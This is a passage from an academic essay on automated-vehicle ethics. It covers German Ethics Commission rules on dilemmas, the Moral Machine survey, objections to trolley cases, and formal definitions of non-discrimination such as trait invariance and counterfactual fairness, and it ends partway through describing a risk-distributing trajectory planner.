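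A usable definition of an unavoidable accident has to specify a moment, a set of manoeuvres and a body of information. The accident is unavoidable if, according to that information, every manoeuvre in the set that the car could begin at that moment would harm someone. Since the car can only estimate what will happen, the definition also needs a threshold, such as a 50% chance of injury. Letter (c) suggests a fairly low threshold, because it refers to unavoidable danger to life rather than unavoidable death.

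Rule 5 requires the car to prevent such situations, and Rule 9 covers what it does once they have arisen. This division leaves a gap, because a learned policy might slow to 30 km/h beside parked vans outside a school but stay at 50 outside a care home. Even if it treated a child and an old man alike from the moment they stepped out, it could hit only the old man because it was driving faster there.

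### How Rule 8 fits with Rule 9

Rule 8 states that decisions in genuine dilemmas cannot be standardised, nor can they be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. According to the BMVI report, this is because such decisions depend on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, and because software cannot replace the judgement of a responsible driver. Rule 9 nevertheless regulates these decisions.

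The two rules are compatible if Rule 8 means only that nobody can write a complete procedure for finding the right answer. Rule 9 forbids certain reasons for choosing an option but does not specify which option to choose. Similarly, a university can forbid examiners to consider a student's gender even though nobody has a formula for grading essays.

Rule 8 is better read as a limit on what manufacturers can claim. They cannot present whatever their software does in a dilemma as the ethically correct solution. The rule cannot mean that engineers should leave dilemmas out of the software, because a trained network will output some trajectory in every situation, and even a car that simply brakes in its lane is following a program. The commission also wanted an independent public body, such as a federal bureau for investigating accidents involving automated vehicles, to evaluate what happened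 and draw lessons from it.

The ban on offsetting is harder to reconcile with Rule 8, because forbidding a car to swerve from three people towards one is a standard answer of the kind that is impossible under Rule 8. The ban on personal distinctions settles much less, because it allows any option as long as the car does not choose by age or gender.

### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants in such situations is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw pictures of a car and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

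Each group had one to five characters, drawn from twenty types that included babies, doctors, criminals and pets. A session had thirteen dilemmas, one completely random and two on each of gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The site also randomized whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate each feature's effect averaged over all the others.

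They measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a younger group than an older one, so when choosing between the two they spared the younger group about three times in four. The other two strong preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Visitors had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over less fit people and executives over homeless people. They cared little whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians.

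Almost half a million visitors answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. These factors made little difference to their preferences and did not reverse any of them.

Countries differed more. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and has a much weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and territories with French influence, and has stronger preferences for the young, for women and for fit people.

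Some of these differences correlate with other features of a society. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and those in countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards people who crossed illegally. The researchers take these correlations as a sign that the answers reflect real attitudes.

The preference for the young conflicts with the ban on distinguishing between people by personal features. Awad and colleagues warn of a strong backlash when an automated car sacrifices children, but they do not conclude that governments must follow the preference. In the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge defended the ban even for a car that must hit either a child or an older person.

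Awad and colleagues think the conflict over numbers is smaller, because they read Rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. This reading is doubtful, because the rule's second sentence bans offsetting victims against one another, and the commission's hesitation was about people who were already in danger.

The survey is good evidence that a rule ignoring age will be unpopular with many people, and that its popularity will vary between countries. It is weaker evidence of what whole populations think, because the visitors chose to take part. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that the sample resembles the internet-connected people most likely to adopt driverless cars early.

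A bigger problem is that visitors to the site judged individual cases, not rules. Someone might save the child in every picture and still oppose a law that ranks people by age. Researchers cannot tell this person from someone who would welcome such a law by looking at the data. Visitors also could not say that age should not matter, except by choosing on some other ground or at random.

A survey also cannot show that a preference should become law. The same visitors favoured executives over homeless people, and hardly anyone would write that into traffic regulations. Following local opinion would also be awkward, because Spain belongs to the Western cluster and France to the Southern one. A car driving from Barcelona to Perpignan would have to change how it weighs lives at the border.

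### Objections to trolley cases

The Moral Machine's dilemmas derive from a thought experiment by the philosopher Philippa Foot. The brakes of a trolley fail, and its driver can either continue and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In a companion case, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the driver may change tracks but the surgeon may not kill the patient, although in both cases one person would die instead of five.

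*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) distinguishes the trolley problem, the puzzle of explaining such differences, from a trolley case, a single choice of this kind. In a trolley case, a collision is unavoidable, and the agent can choose who is harmed and knows what each choice will lead to. Critics doubt that real accidents meet these conditions. The main reply is *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019).

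**Uncertain outcomes.** Goodall gives the example of a bus that veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge and crash severely, hit the bus head-on in a moderate crash, or try to squeeze past. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane, but leads to a severe one if it doesn't. Suppose a severe crash counts as 100 units of harm and a moderate one as 40. If the bus returns with probability p, squeezing past has an expected harm of 100 × (1 − p), so it is better than the head-on crash only if p is above 0.6. The decision depends on a forecast, which trolley cases don't involve. Nyholm and Smids, in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, conclude that reasoning about risks is different in kind from choosing between known outcomes.

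Keeling answers with the standard theory of decisions under risk. The car considers several possible worlds ω₁, ..., ωₙ, such as one in which the bus returns and one in which it doesn't. It assigns each world a degree of belief cr(ωᵢ), and an action a leads to an outcome a(ωᵢ) in each. If u is the moral value of an outcome, the car should choose the action that maximises

Σᵢ cr(ωᵢ) · u(a(ωᵢ))

Trolley cases don't inform the degrees of belief, but Keeling argues that they help to determine u. In the bridge example, someone still has to decide that a severe crash counts as 100 and a moderate one as 40.

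This reply succeeds only if the morality of risk depends entirely on the value of outcomes. An action that is certain to kill one person and an action that gives each of a hundred people a 1% chance of dying both have one expected death, but many people would think the first worse because one person bears all the risk. No case with certain outcomes can show whether they are right. That question matters a great deal to engineers who build planners to distribute risk.

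Trolley cases usually leave out questions of responsibility and law, such as who caused the danger and what the manufacturer owes its passengers. Nyholm and Smids consider both relevant to real crashes. Keeling grants that trolley cases cannot give the whole answer, but argues that the facts they include remain relevant when other relevant facts are added. For example, if the difference between killing and letting die matters, it still matters when one of the people involved has run a red light.

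However, considering responsibility can reverse the verdict. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, assumes that one should divert the trolley from five people to one. He nevertheless concludes that an automated car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if this imposes a risk on others, and he bases this conclusion on how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed. If he is right, applying the trolley verdict to the car would give the wrong answer, so engineers can use trolley cases to identify facts to consider but cannot safely rely on their verdicts.

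Nobody knows how often drivers face dilemmas. As Awad and colleagues point out, drivers who die cannot report one, and those who survive may not have noticed it. Himmelreich, although a critic of trolley cases, rejects the objection that they are rare, because even very rare situations will eventually occur and the software will have to do something in them. Keeling argues that trolley cases would be relevant even if they never occurred. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps predict how real gases behave although no ideal gas exists. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise holds that critics must identify a difference that blocks the inference from trolley cases to accidents, and that a lack of realism is not enough.

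The rarity of dilemmas works better as an argument about where to spend effort. Suppose a fleet would cause 1,000 deaths, and that in ten of these cases a better choice of victim would have saved a life. Reducing all crashes by 2% would save twice as many people as resolving every dilemma perfectly. Keeling quotes Julian De Freitas and two co-authors, who say that the improvements people expect are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas".

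Keeling agrees that trolley cases will not make cars better at avoiding harm, but thinks they can test the claim that avoiding harm is the main goal. In his example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving everyone else. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to run him over. Most people would reject that, so something else must matter too. The ban on personal distinctions also concerns more than the amount of harm, because one person dies whether the car hits the younger victim or the older one.

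**Too little control.** Himmelreich himself objects that an unavoidable collision and a real choice rarely occur together. If the car's systems have failed, it probably cannot choose. If they work and the car is moving slowly, swerving into a wall may only injure the passenger while staying on course kills the pedestrian, so the harms are not equal. If the car is moving fast enough for hitting the wall to kill the passenger, it probably has too little time to steer. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* concludes from vehicle dynamics that the car should make its best emergency stop in all such cases.

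This works well for choices between a passenger and a pedestrian, but less well for choices between two pedestrians. Suppose the car from the braking example is one second away from two people standing side by side. If it uses all its grip to brake, it hits at 33 km/h. If it uses a little of that grip to steer, it still hits at only 34 km/h but moves about half a metre sideways, which may decide which of the two gets hit. (This ignores the short delay before steering takes effect.) Such a small sideways movement would also be easy to overlook in a crash report.

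A real car may also be unable to detect that someone is elderly or even how many people are in a group, whereas the Moral Machine's scenarios specified these details with certainty. But a learned policy can still treat people differently without a reliable label for age, because it can respond to posture or clothing that tends to go with age.

Himmelreich objects that trolley cases invite people to write explicit rules, which is not how neural networks work. Keeling considers this objection decisive against algorithms that take a list of possible victims and calculate whom to hit. One such algorithm, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and chooses the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance.

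Keeling responds by separating a procedure for making decisions from a standard for judging them. A utilitarian can judge actions by how much happiness they produce without wanting people to calculate happiness before they act. This distinction is essential for learned policies because an inspector can use Rule 9 to judge a network's behaviour without finding the rule in its code.

People disagree about morality, so Himmelreich thinks society needs a compromise more than it needs an individual's answer to a trolley case. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the result, but denies that adding up preferences is enough, because a majority can support something immoral. Germany combined the two approaches when its elected parliament adopted a rule that a commission had defended with moral and constitutional arguments.

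### Everyday driving

Himmelreich proposes studying ordinary situations instead, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning left across oncoming traffic. A human driver decides these case by case, but software repeats the same behaviour across a fleet. Values other than safety also matter, since a car that stopped at every possible danger would hardly get anywhere.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked eighteen experts on automated vehicles about one such case. A car is taking its passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but the car may not legally cross the solid double lines, and it can see no legal place to overtake ahead. It can stay behind the cyclist, squeeze past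 within the lane or cross the lines illegally to leave more room.

Suryana and colleagues found thirteen categories of reasons that the experts they interviewed thought should guide a car's manoeuvres. In the cyclist case, the experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rules. Their framework, based on these answers, lets a car break a traffic rule when strict compliance would undermine more important values. This would be hard to reconcile with section 1e(2) of the German Act, which requires autonomous vehicles to comply with traffic law. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts and further referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter than of how much weight each deserves.

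Everyday driving still raises a form of the trolley problem. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan describe a statistical version, in which small choices over many trips add up to a decision about who gets hurt. All three also worked on the Moral Machine.

Suppose a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year while traffic is coming the other way. At one passing distance, its cars hit 20 cyclists and 10 oncoming vehicles a year. If they drive 20 centimetres closer to the cyclists, they hit 25 cyclists and 5 oncoming vehicles. Whoever chooses the distance therefore moves five collisions a year from one group to the other, even though almost every overtake ends safely at either distance and none looks like a dilemma. The same happens if nobody chooses the distance and a network learns it from human drivers.

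The statistical version differs from Foot's case because nobody knows in advance which cyclists will be hit. The Ethics Commission defended general programming on the same ground. But a policy can still disadvantage a group when the individual victims are unknown. If a car regularly leaves older cyclists less room than younger ones, more of the older ones will be hit, even though nobody could detect a preference from a single trip.

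Dilemmas can still be useful in testing. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* criticises developers who use them to validate a system's decisions, arguing that this misunderstands the purpose of thought experiments. The criticism applies to any test that marks an answer as correct, because under Rule 8, genuine dilemmas have no answer beyond question. But an inspector can test the personal-features rule without deciding whether the car should swerve or stay in its lane, by running the same unavoidable collision twice, changing only the pedestrian's age, and checking whether the car steers differently. A difference between the two runs would count as evidence of discrimination.

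Such a test needs a fixed starting moment. If it begins one second before impact, it will miss a car that brakes three seconds before hitting a child but only 1.5 seconds before hitting an older man. Starting earlier would reveal the difference, but letter (c) might not forbid that difference, because the danger was still avoidable at three seconds. The same problem arises with the cyclists, because a specification limited to unavoidable accidents would allow a car to pass older people 20 centimetres closer on every trip.

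## Stating non-discrimination as a mathematical property

A specification could define non-discrimination as the car behaving the same way when a collision is run twice with only the pedestrian's age changed. It could instead remove age from the software, require equal risk for people of all ages, or let age affect only the car's forecasts. A policy can satisfy one of these conditions while violating another, so whoever writes the specification has to choose among them.

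Let g be a protected trait of one person in the scene, such as being a child or an adult. Let u be everything else, including positions, speeds, the road and the weather. A driving policy π takes the scene and returns an action π(g, u), such as a trajectory.

### Trait blindness

A policy is blind to a trait if no input and no cost term encodes it. If In(π) is the set of variables that the software reads, including those in its cost function, the condition is

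g ∉ In(π)

An inspector can check this condition in a hand-written planner by reading the code. But it concerns what the software contains rather than what the car does, so it can be too strict or too weak.

Requiring software to be blind to a trait is too strict when it uses the trait harmlessly. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) examines the German government's software for calculating wage tax. The software is not blind to religion, which it takes as an input because it also calculates church tax. It has 35 inputs, far too many to test every combination, but an automated analysis of the versions from 2015 to 2023 proved that religion never affects the wage tax. A car could likewise use a pedestrian's age to choose a warning sound without letting it affect the steering.

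Blindness is too weak because of proxies, features that correlate with the trait. A planner without an age field may still receive each person's height, and if it leaves more room for anyone under 1.4 metres, it treats most children differently from most adults. If engineers delete height as well, gait and clothing still carry much of the same information.

Deleting a trait can even make the treatment less fair. Teuber and Beckert show this with a model of car insurance adapted from Kusner and colleagues (2017):

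engine power = 3 · gender + 8 · aggressiveness

accident risk = 20 · aggressiveness

Gender is 0 or 1, and aggressiveness lies between 0 and 1. The insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can observe only their engine power and gender. If it ignores gender, it mistakes the 3 extra units of engine power associated with gender for aggressiveness, and about 36% of customers would have received a different decision if their gender had been different. If it uses gender, it can subtract those 3 units, and no customer's decision would change with their gender.

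The same mistake could happen at a kerb. Suppose a young woman normally walks at 1.4 metres per second and slows to 0.8 before stopping, while an old man's normal pace is 0.9. A planner that ignores age might treat any speed below 1.0 as a sign that someone is about to stop. It would correctly predict that the woman will stop, but it would also mistake the man's normal pace for slowing down and drive on as he stepped into the road.

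### Trait invariance

A policy is trait-invariant if changing the trait never changes the action:

π(g₁, u) = π(g₂, u) for all g₁, g₂ and u

A version with a tolerance ε requires d(π(g₁, u), π(g₂, u)) ≤ ε, where d measures how far apart two actions are. For trajectories, d could be the largest distance in metres between the positions on the two paths at any one moment.

Teuber and Beckert call the exact version "unconditional noninterference". The idea comes from computer security, where a program must not let secret inputs influence its public outputs. In driving, the pedestrian's age is the secret input and the car's movement is the public output. If the policy is invariant, an observer who knows everything else about the scene learns nothing about the pedestrian's age by watching the car.

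Inspectors can check some rules, such as the ban on running red lights, one journey at a time. The car obeys such a rule if none of its possible journeys violates it. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call this kind of rule a trace property, where a trace is the record of one journey. Formally, a trace property is a set of permitted traces.

A single recording cannot show whether a car satisfies trait invariance. Suppose a recording shows a car passing a child with a gap of 1.5 metres. If the car would have left an adult the same gap, its behaviour is consistent with invariance. If it would have left the adult only 1.0 metre, it violates invariance, yet the recording is identical in both cases. Invariance is therefore a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs, for which Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set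 of permitted sets of traces. Two runs that differ only in the trait are enough to disprove invariance, but proving it requires an argument about every such pair.

Crash data alone cannot show whether a car would have treated someone else differently. The German government's 2021 bill required the owners of autonomous vehicles to store thirteen kinds of data, including speed and acceleration, after events such as accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, but none of these data describe the people around the car. Even a full video would show only how the car treated one person, so investigators would have to run the software again with someone else in that person's place.

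A non-discrimination requirement also affects the language in which engineers write specifications. Temporal logics are formal languages for statements such as "the car always stops before the line". Micinski, Rabe and Sánchez (2014) point out that the standard ones can refer to only one run at a time, and propose two logics, HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, that can compare several. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how self-composition turns some hyperproperties into ordinary properties of a derived system, such as two copies of the software running side by side, so tools for ordinary properties remain useful.

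A design that leaves choices open can also permit discrimination. Suppose a checking layer accepts any gap between 1.0 and 1.5 metres, regardless of who is standing there. The network inside could still leave 1.5 metres for young people and 1.0 for old ones. Clarkson and Schneider give an abstract version of this problem, in which a system may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a developer can implement the system so that it always outputs the secret, and the design allows every run. An authority that has approved an age-neutral range must therefore still examine the finished software.

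### Equal gaps or equal risk

Risk parity concerns what happens to people rather than what the car does. Let R(g, c) be the probability that the car hits a person with trait g in a situation of type c, such as passing someone at the kerb at 30 km/h. With a tolerance δ, the condition is

|R(g₁, c) − R(g₂, c)| ≤ δ for all g₁, g₂ and c

Suppose a car passes people standing at the kerb. With a gap of 1.0 metre, the risk of a crash is 1 in 100,000 for an adult and 3 in 100,000 for a child, because children are more likely to step out suddenly. Widening the gap to 1.5 metres lowers the child's risk to 1 in 100,000.

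| | Same gap for everyone | Wider gap for children |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for adults | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Gap for children | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Adult's risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Child's risk | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Trait invariance | Passes | Fails |
| Risk parity | Fails | Passes |

If a fleet passes ten million adults and ten million children a year, the same-gap policy hits 100 adults and 300 children, while the wider-gap policy hits 100 of each. Most people would prefer to give children the wider gap, provided the extra half metre does not endanger oncoming traffic, but doing so violates trait invariance.

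Teuber and Beckert prove that exact invariance gives every group the same distribution of decisions, as long as the trait is statistically independent of the rest of the scene. The theorem doesn't guarantee the same distribution of crashes. Independence is also a strong assumption on the road, since a car meets more children outside schools than outside care homes.

A developer could achieve risk parity by passing adults so closely that their risk also rises to 3 in 100,000. The fleet would then hit 600 people a year instead of 400, and no child would be safer. A specification therefore needs a second condition, that nobody's risk may rise. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a European Commission expert group proposed that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving. The group applied this to each new model and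 each software update, so a safe older model could not compensate for a dangerous new one.

Parity can also hold when unequal treatment averages out. Suppose a car brakes late for older people by day and for younger people by night, and early otherwise. Late braking carries a risk of 3 in 100,000 and early braking a risk of 1 in 100,000. If each group is out equally often by day and by night, both face an average risk of 2 in 100,000, even though the car always uses age to decide when to brake. Comparing the groups separately by day and by night would expose the pattern, but an evaluator would have to think of splitting the data that way. Parity is also a hyperproperty, since an average depends on all the runs, but no single pair of runs can disprove it.

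The expert group's main argument for moving towards parity is that traffic already distributes harm unequally. If cyclists' share of deaths exceeds their share of the time people spend on the road, policymakers may require cars to slow down for them or leave them more room. The group suggested similar caution around young children, because their movements are harder to predict. It attached three conditions: the car must be able to recognise these people reliably, their risk must be high relative to their time on the road, and the total harm to others must not rise above its current level.

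German traffic law already uses both kinds of rule. The *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2013), the country's traffic regulations, requires motor vehicles overtaking pedestrians or cyclists to leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, whatever the person's age. This rule covers overtaking, so it arguably does not apply to people standing at the kerb. The same regulations also require extra care around children, older people and people who need help. An invariant car could obey both rules only by driving past every adult as carefully as it drives past a child, which would be very safe but slow on a busy shopping street.

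### Influence through forecasts only

The causal version permits age to affect the car's forecast of how someone will move, but not the value the car places on that person's life. Suppose the planner receives the forecast m as a separate input, so that its action is π(g, m, u). The condition is

π(g₁, m, u) = π(g₂, m, u) for all g₁, g₂, m and u

Once the forecast is fixed, changing the person's age must not change the action. The wider-gap policy passes only if it would also leave 1.5 metres for an adult with the same forecast as the child, such as someone staggering along the kerb.

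The policy from the earlier example that gives double weight to a child's life fails the test, because it would steer the other way with two adults and the same forecasts.

Teuber and Beckert's "restricted information flow" is closely related. It allows a program to treat people differently only if they fall into different categories, which the developer has to state openly. In their example, a lender requires a higher credit score from applicants close to retirement, and an auditor can then argue about whether this exception is justified. In driving, the categories could be forecasts, and the condition would be

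if m(g₁, u) = m(g₂, u), then π(g₁, u) = π(g₂, u)

This property has a loophole. If the forecast for a child always differs at least slightly from the forecast for an adult in the same place, the "if" condition is never met, and a policy that counts a child's life double still passes. The causal version closes the loophole by treating the forecast as a separate input, so an inspector can give the planner an adult's forecast together with a child's age. This test is simple in a modular stack, but an end-to-end network may have no place to insert a forecast. The causal version is therefore hardest to check in end-to-end networks, where an unplanned preference would also be hardest to find.

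Because a developer can hide a preference inside a forecast, the specification also needs to require that forecasts match what people actually do. It needs to state, too, whether age may affect the car's estimate of how badly a collision would injure someone. Such an estimate is neither a forecast of movement nor an explicit value placed on a life, so the formula does not settle the question.

### Which property the law requires

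The causal version of non-discrimination, limited to situations where danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, fits letter (c) of the German statute best because a forecast does not assign anyone a weight. Blindness would fit badly because the car would break the traffic rules on children and older people.

The reason for the ban also suggests that it concerns how lives are valued. *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) describes the concern that letting algorithms decide over life and death could be seen as endorsing the idea that some lives are worth more than others. A car's prediction that children run more often than adults implies nothing about the worth of either.

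Each of the other readings has arguments in its favour. In support of blindness, the Bundesregierung's memorandum to the bill says that the rule is meant to set a framework for "programming parameters" (*Programmierungsparameter*). This supports reading "provide for" narrowly, as covering only what engineers designed. A network without an age input would then comply, whatever it had learned.

The English text of Rule 9 bans "any distinction", which supports trait invariance, while the German text is closer to the causal version.

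The commission's condition for general programming, that it reduce everyone's risk "in equal measure", differs from risk parity. Suppose human drivers passing people at the kerb cause 2 crashes per 100,000 adults and 6 per 100,000 children. The same-gap policy cuts these figures to 1 and 3, halving the risk for both groups. The wider-gap policy cuts them to 1 and 1, which halves the adults' risk but reduces the children's by five-sixths. If "equal measure" means an equal percentage, only the same-gap policy meets the condition, although it leaves children in three times as much danger as the wider-gap policy does. If it means an equal number of crashes avoided, neither policy meets it.

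The European expert group suggested instead that a car's behaviour in dilemma situations could emerge from the same principles that distribute risk in ordinary traffic, and maintained that giving cyclists extra room does not mean valuing their safety more than other people's. This is convincing as a statement of motive, but the motive may make no difference to the software. If a planner multiplies the risk to a child by 1.5 to correct an existing inequality, the calculation is the same as if its developer thought a child's life was worth 1.5 times as much. Letter (c) would require the developer to switch this factor off once danger to life becomes unavoidable.

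Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated vehicles to consider pedestrians and passengers equally and to adapt their driving to protect vulnerable people. The causal version can accommodate most of this, but a specification would have to define the limits of that adaptation.

### When two scenes differ only in the trait

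The formulas treat g as a separate variable, but a camera image has no such variable. For a network that works from images, someone has to supply a set Q of image pairs that count as differing only in the trait. Invariance then becomes

d(π(x), π(x′)) ≤ ε for every pair (x, x′) in Q

Whoever chooses Q can strongly influence the result. Suppose an inspector wants to replace an adult with a child. Changing only an age label leaves the image unchanged, so every camera-based policy passes. Changing only the face puts a child's face on an adult's body, a combination the car will never encounter. Replacing the whole person also changes height, gait and speed, which may justify a different response from the car.

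Computer scientists have studied this problem in other fields, such as lending. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) examines whether a male applicant with a 60% probability of getting a loan would have the same probability if he were a woman. Changing only the gender entry does not answer the question, because other entries may depend on gender.

Kusner and colleagues proposed a solution in 2017, which they called counterfactual fairness. A decision about someone is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's trait been different from the start, with all the consequences of that difference. The calculation needs a causal model, a set of equations showing which features depend on which. It has three steps:

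1. From what is known about the actual person, infer the background facts B that do not depend on the trait, such as being in a hurry.
2. Set the trait to its other value and use the causal model to recompute everything that depends on it, such as height and walking speed.
3. Run the policy on the new scene and compare the actions.

If π_g(B) is the action the policy takes when the model builds the scene from B with the trait set to g, the condition, in the form that Teuber and Beckert use, is

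P(π_g₁(B) = a | G = g₁, U = u) = P(π_g₂(B) = a | G = g₁, U = u)

for every action a. Both sides refer to the same actual person, who has trait g₁ and features u.

Counterfactual fairness is too strong a condition for driving if applied without exceptions. A man of forty who crosses a 3.5-metre lane at 1.4 metres per second needs 2.5 seconds. At eighty, in just as much of a hurry, he might manage 0.9 metres per second and need 3.9 seconds. Counterfactual fairness would require the car to behave identically in both cases, even though at eighty he is still in the lane after 2.5 seconds. A later variant, path-dependent counterfactual fairness, allows a trait to act through approved causal paths. Approving the path from age through walking speed to the car's waiting time, but not the path through the value of a life, gives the causal version again without a separate forecast input.

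The causal model then becomes part of the specification, and the verdict can depend on it. Teuber and Beckert compared two loan programs, one that uses only a credit score and one that also uses age in some cases. They measured how strongly age affected each program's decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. When they assumed that credit scores were independent of age, the effect was 0 for the program that ignored age and 0.2 for the other. When they assumed that people of different ages live in different areas and that where they live affects their credit scores, the effect was larger for the program that ignored age, at 0.27 compared with 0.23. A manufacturer and an authority with different causal models could also disagree about which of two driving policies discriminates more. Teuber and Beckert recommend publishing all assumptions with any proof, so that developers cannot use the proof as a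 seal of approval that nobody understands.

Visibility causes a similar problem. A parked car may hide a small child completely but leave an adult in the same position visible from the chest up. An inspector who replaces the adult with the child therefore can't keep both position and visibility the same. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), an analysis of fairness in pedestrian detection, examines pose and occlusion, the blocking of a person from view. A specification for the self-driving car's actions also has to deal with pose and occlusion.

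A man and a woman can have the same height, speed and position, so realistic pairs can differ only in gender, and the same is true of skin colour. Age and disability are harder to isolate because they often change how a person moves. A sensible specification could therefore require trait invariance for gender and skin colour, and use the causal version for age and constitution.

### Choosing a tolerance

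A network will rarely produce exactly the same trajectory for two different images, even if the only difference is the colour of someone's coat. Almost every learned policy would therefore fail a requirement of exact invariance, so the specification needs a tolerance.

One way to choose the tolerance is to measure how much the trajectory varies between people who share a trait such as age. If changing an adult's coat moves the path by up to 4 centimetres and replacing the adult with an older one moves it by 30 centimetres, the age difference clearly matters. The disadvantage is that an erratic policy gets a larger tolerance, because its trajectory varies more even between people who share the trait.

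A tolerance in metres is also easy to get wrong. A tolerance of 0.5 metres would accept the wider-gap policy, but it would also accept a policy that drives half a metre closer to children than to adults. Inspectors must also compare ages that are far apart. If the gap shrinks by 10 centimetres with every five years of age, neighbouring age groups differ only slightly, but a five-year-old gets 1.5 metres more than an eighty-year-old.

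Tiny differences can matter in an emergency. The car in the earlier braking example needed 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it reacts a tenth of a second later to a pedestrian 19 metres away, it hits her at 17 km/h instead of stopping just in front of her.

It therefore makes more sense to set the tolerance in terms of risk. An inspector takes the action the car chose for an adult and the action it chose for a child, and estimates how dangerous each would be for the same person. If r(a; g, u) is the risk that action a poses to a person with trait g, the condition is

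|r(π(g₁, u); g, u) − r(π(g₂, u); g, u)| ≤ δ for all g, g₁, g₂ and u

In the passing example, the child's crash risk would be 3 in 100,000 at the adult's gap and 1 in 100,000 at the child's own gap. The difference of 2 in 100,000 is small for one encounter but amounts to 200 extra crashes over ten million passes, so the tolerance δ has to depend on how often the situation occurs. Neither Rule 9 nor letter (c) gives a figure for δ.

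## Distributing risk when planning a path

A tolerance stated as a risk is useful only if someone can calculate the risk a path poses to each person. Some experimental planners calculate this while driving and then apply explicit ethical rules to the result. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe one from the Technical University of Munich in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* and have published its code.

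### From candidate paths to individual risks

The planner repeats four steps throughout a drive:

1. It generates many candidate trajectories from the car's current position and speed, and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user, including the car's own occupants.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. A trajectory drops to a lower level if, for example, it exceeds a maximum acceptable risk.
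3. It takes the highest level that contains any trajectories and calculates a cost for each of them.
4. It follows the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step and then starts again.

Each person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, as in the simple cost function in the first section: R = p · H, with H on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate p, a neural network forecasts each road user's most likely path and puts a normal distribution around it. The planner then calculates the probability of the car hitting that person at each future moment.

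H is the estimated probability of at least a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted it to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. For a road user A who collides with B, the formulas are

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

where the m's are masses, the v's are speeds and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The c's come from the crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Δv is roughly how much the collision changes A's speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), her speed changes by 13.2 metres per second and the car's by only 0.7.

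The planner defines a person's risk as the highest value of p · H at any moment along a trajectory. Adding up the values for successive moments would count the same collision several times.

The researchers deliberately left age, gender and quality of life out of the harm model, but mass correlates with age. If a 25 kg child stood in the pedestrian's place, the child's speed would change by 13.7 metres per second instead of 13.2, so a planner that estimated each pedestrian's mass would predict slightly more harm to the child. Using one standard mass for all pedestrians avoids this difference.

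Geisslinger and colleagues also decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, which causes a problem under German law. Suppose the car has a 10% chance of badly breaking someone's leg on one path and a 9% chance of killing someone on another. If both count as serious injuries with H = 1, the risks are 0.10 and 0.09, so the planner chooses the path that may kill. But letter (b) of section 1e(2) makes human life the highest priority.

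### Five principles for choosing a path

The planner's cost function combines risk with comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part is

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

where the w's are weights. The terms express four principles, and a fifth works outside the formula:

- **Total risk:** J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- **Equality:** J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users.
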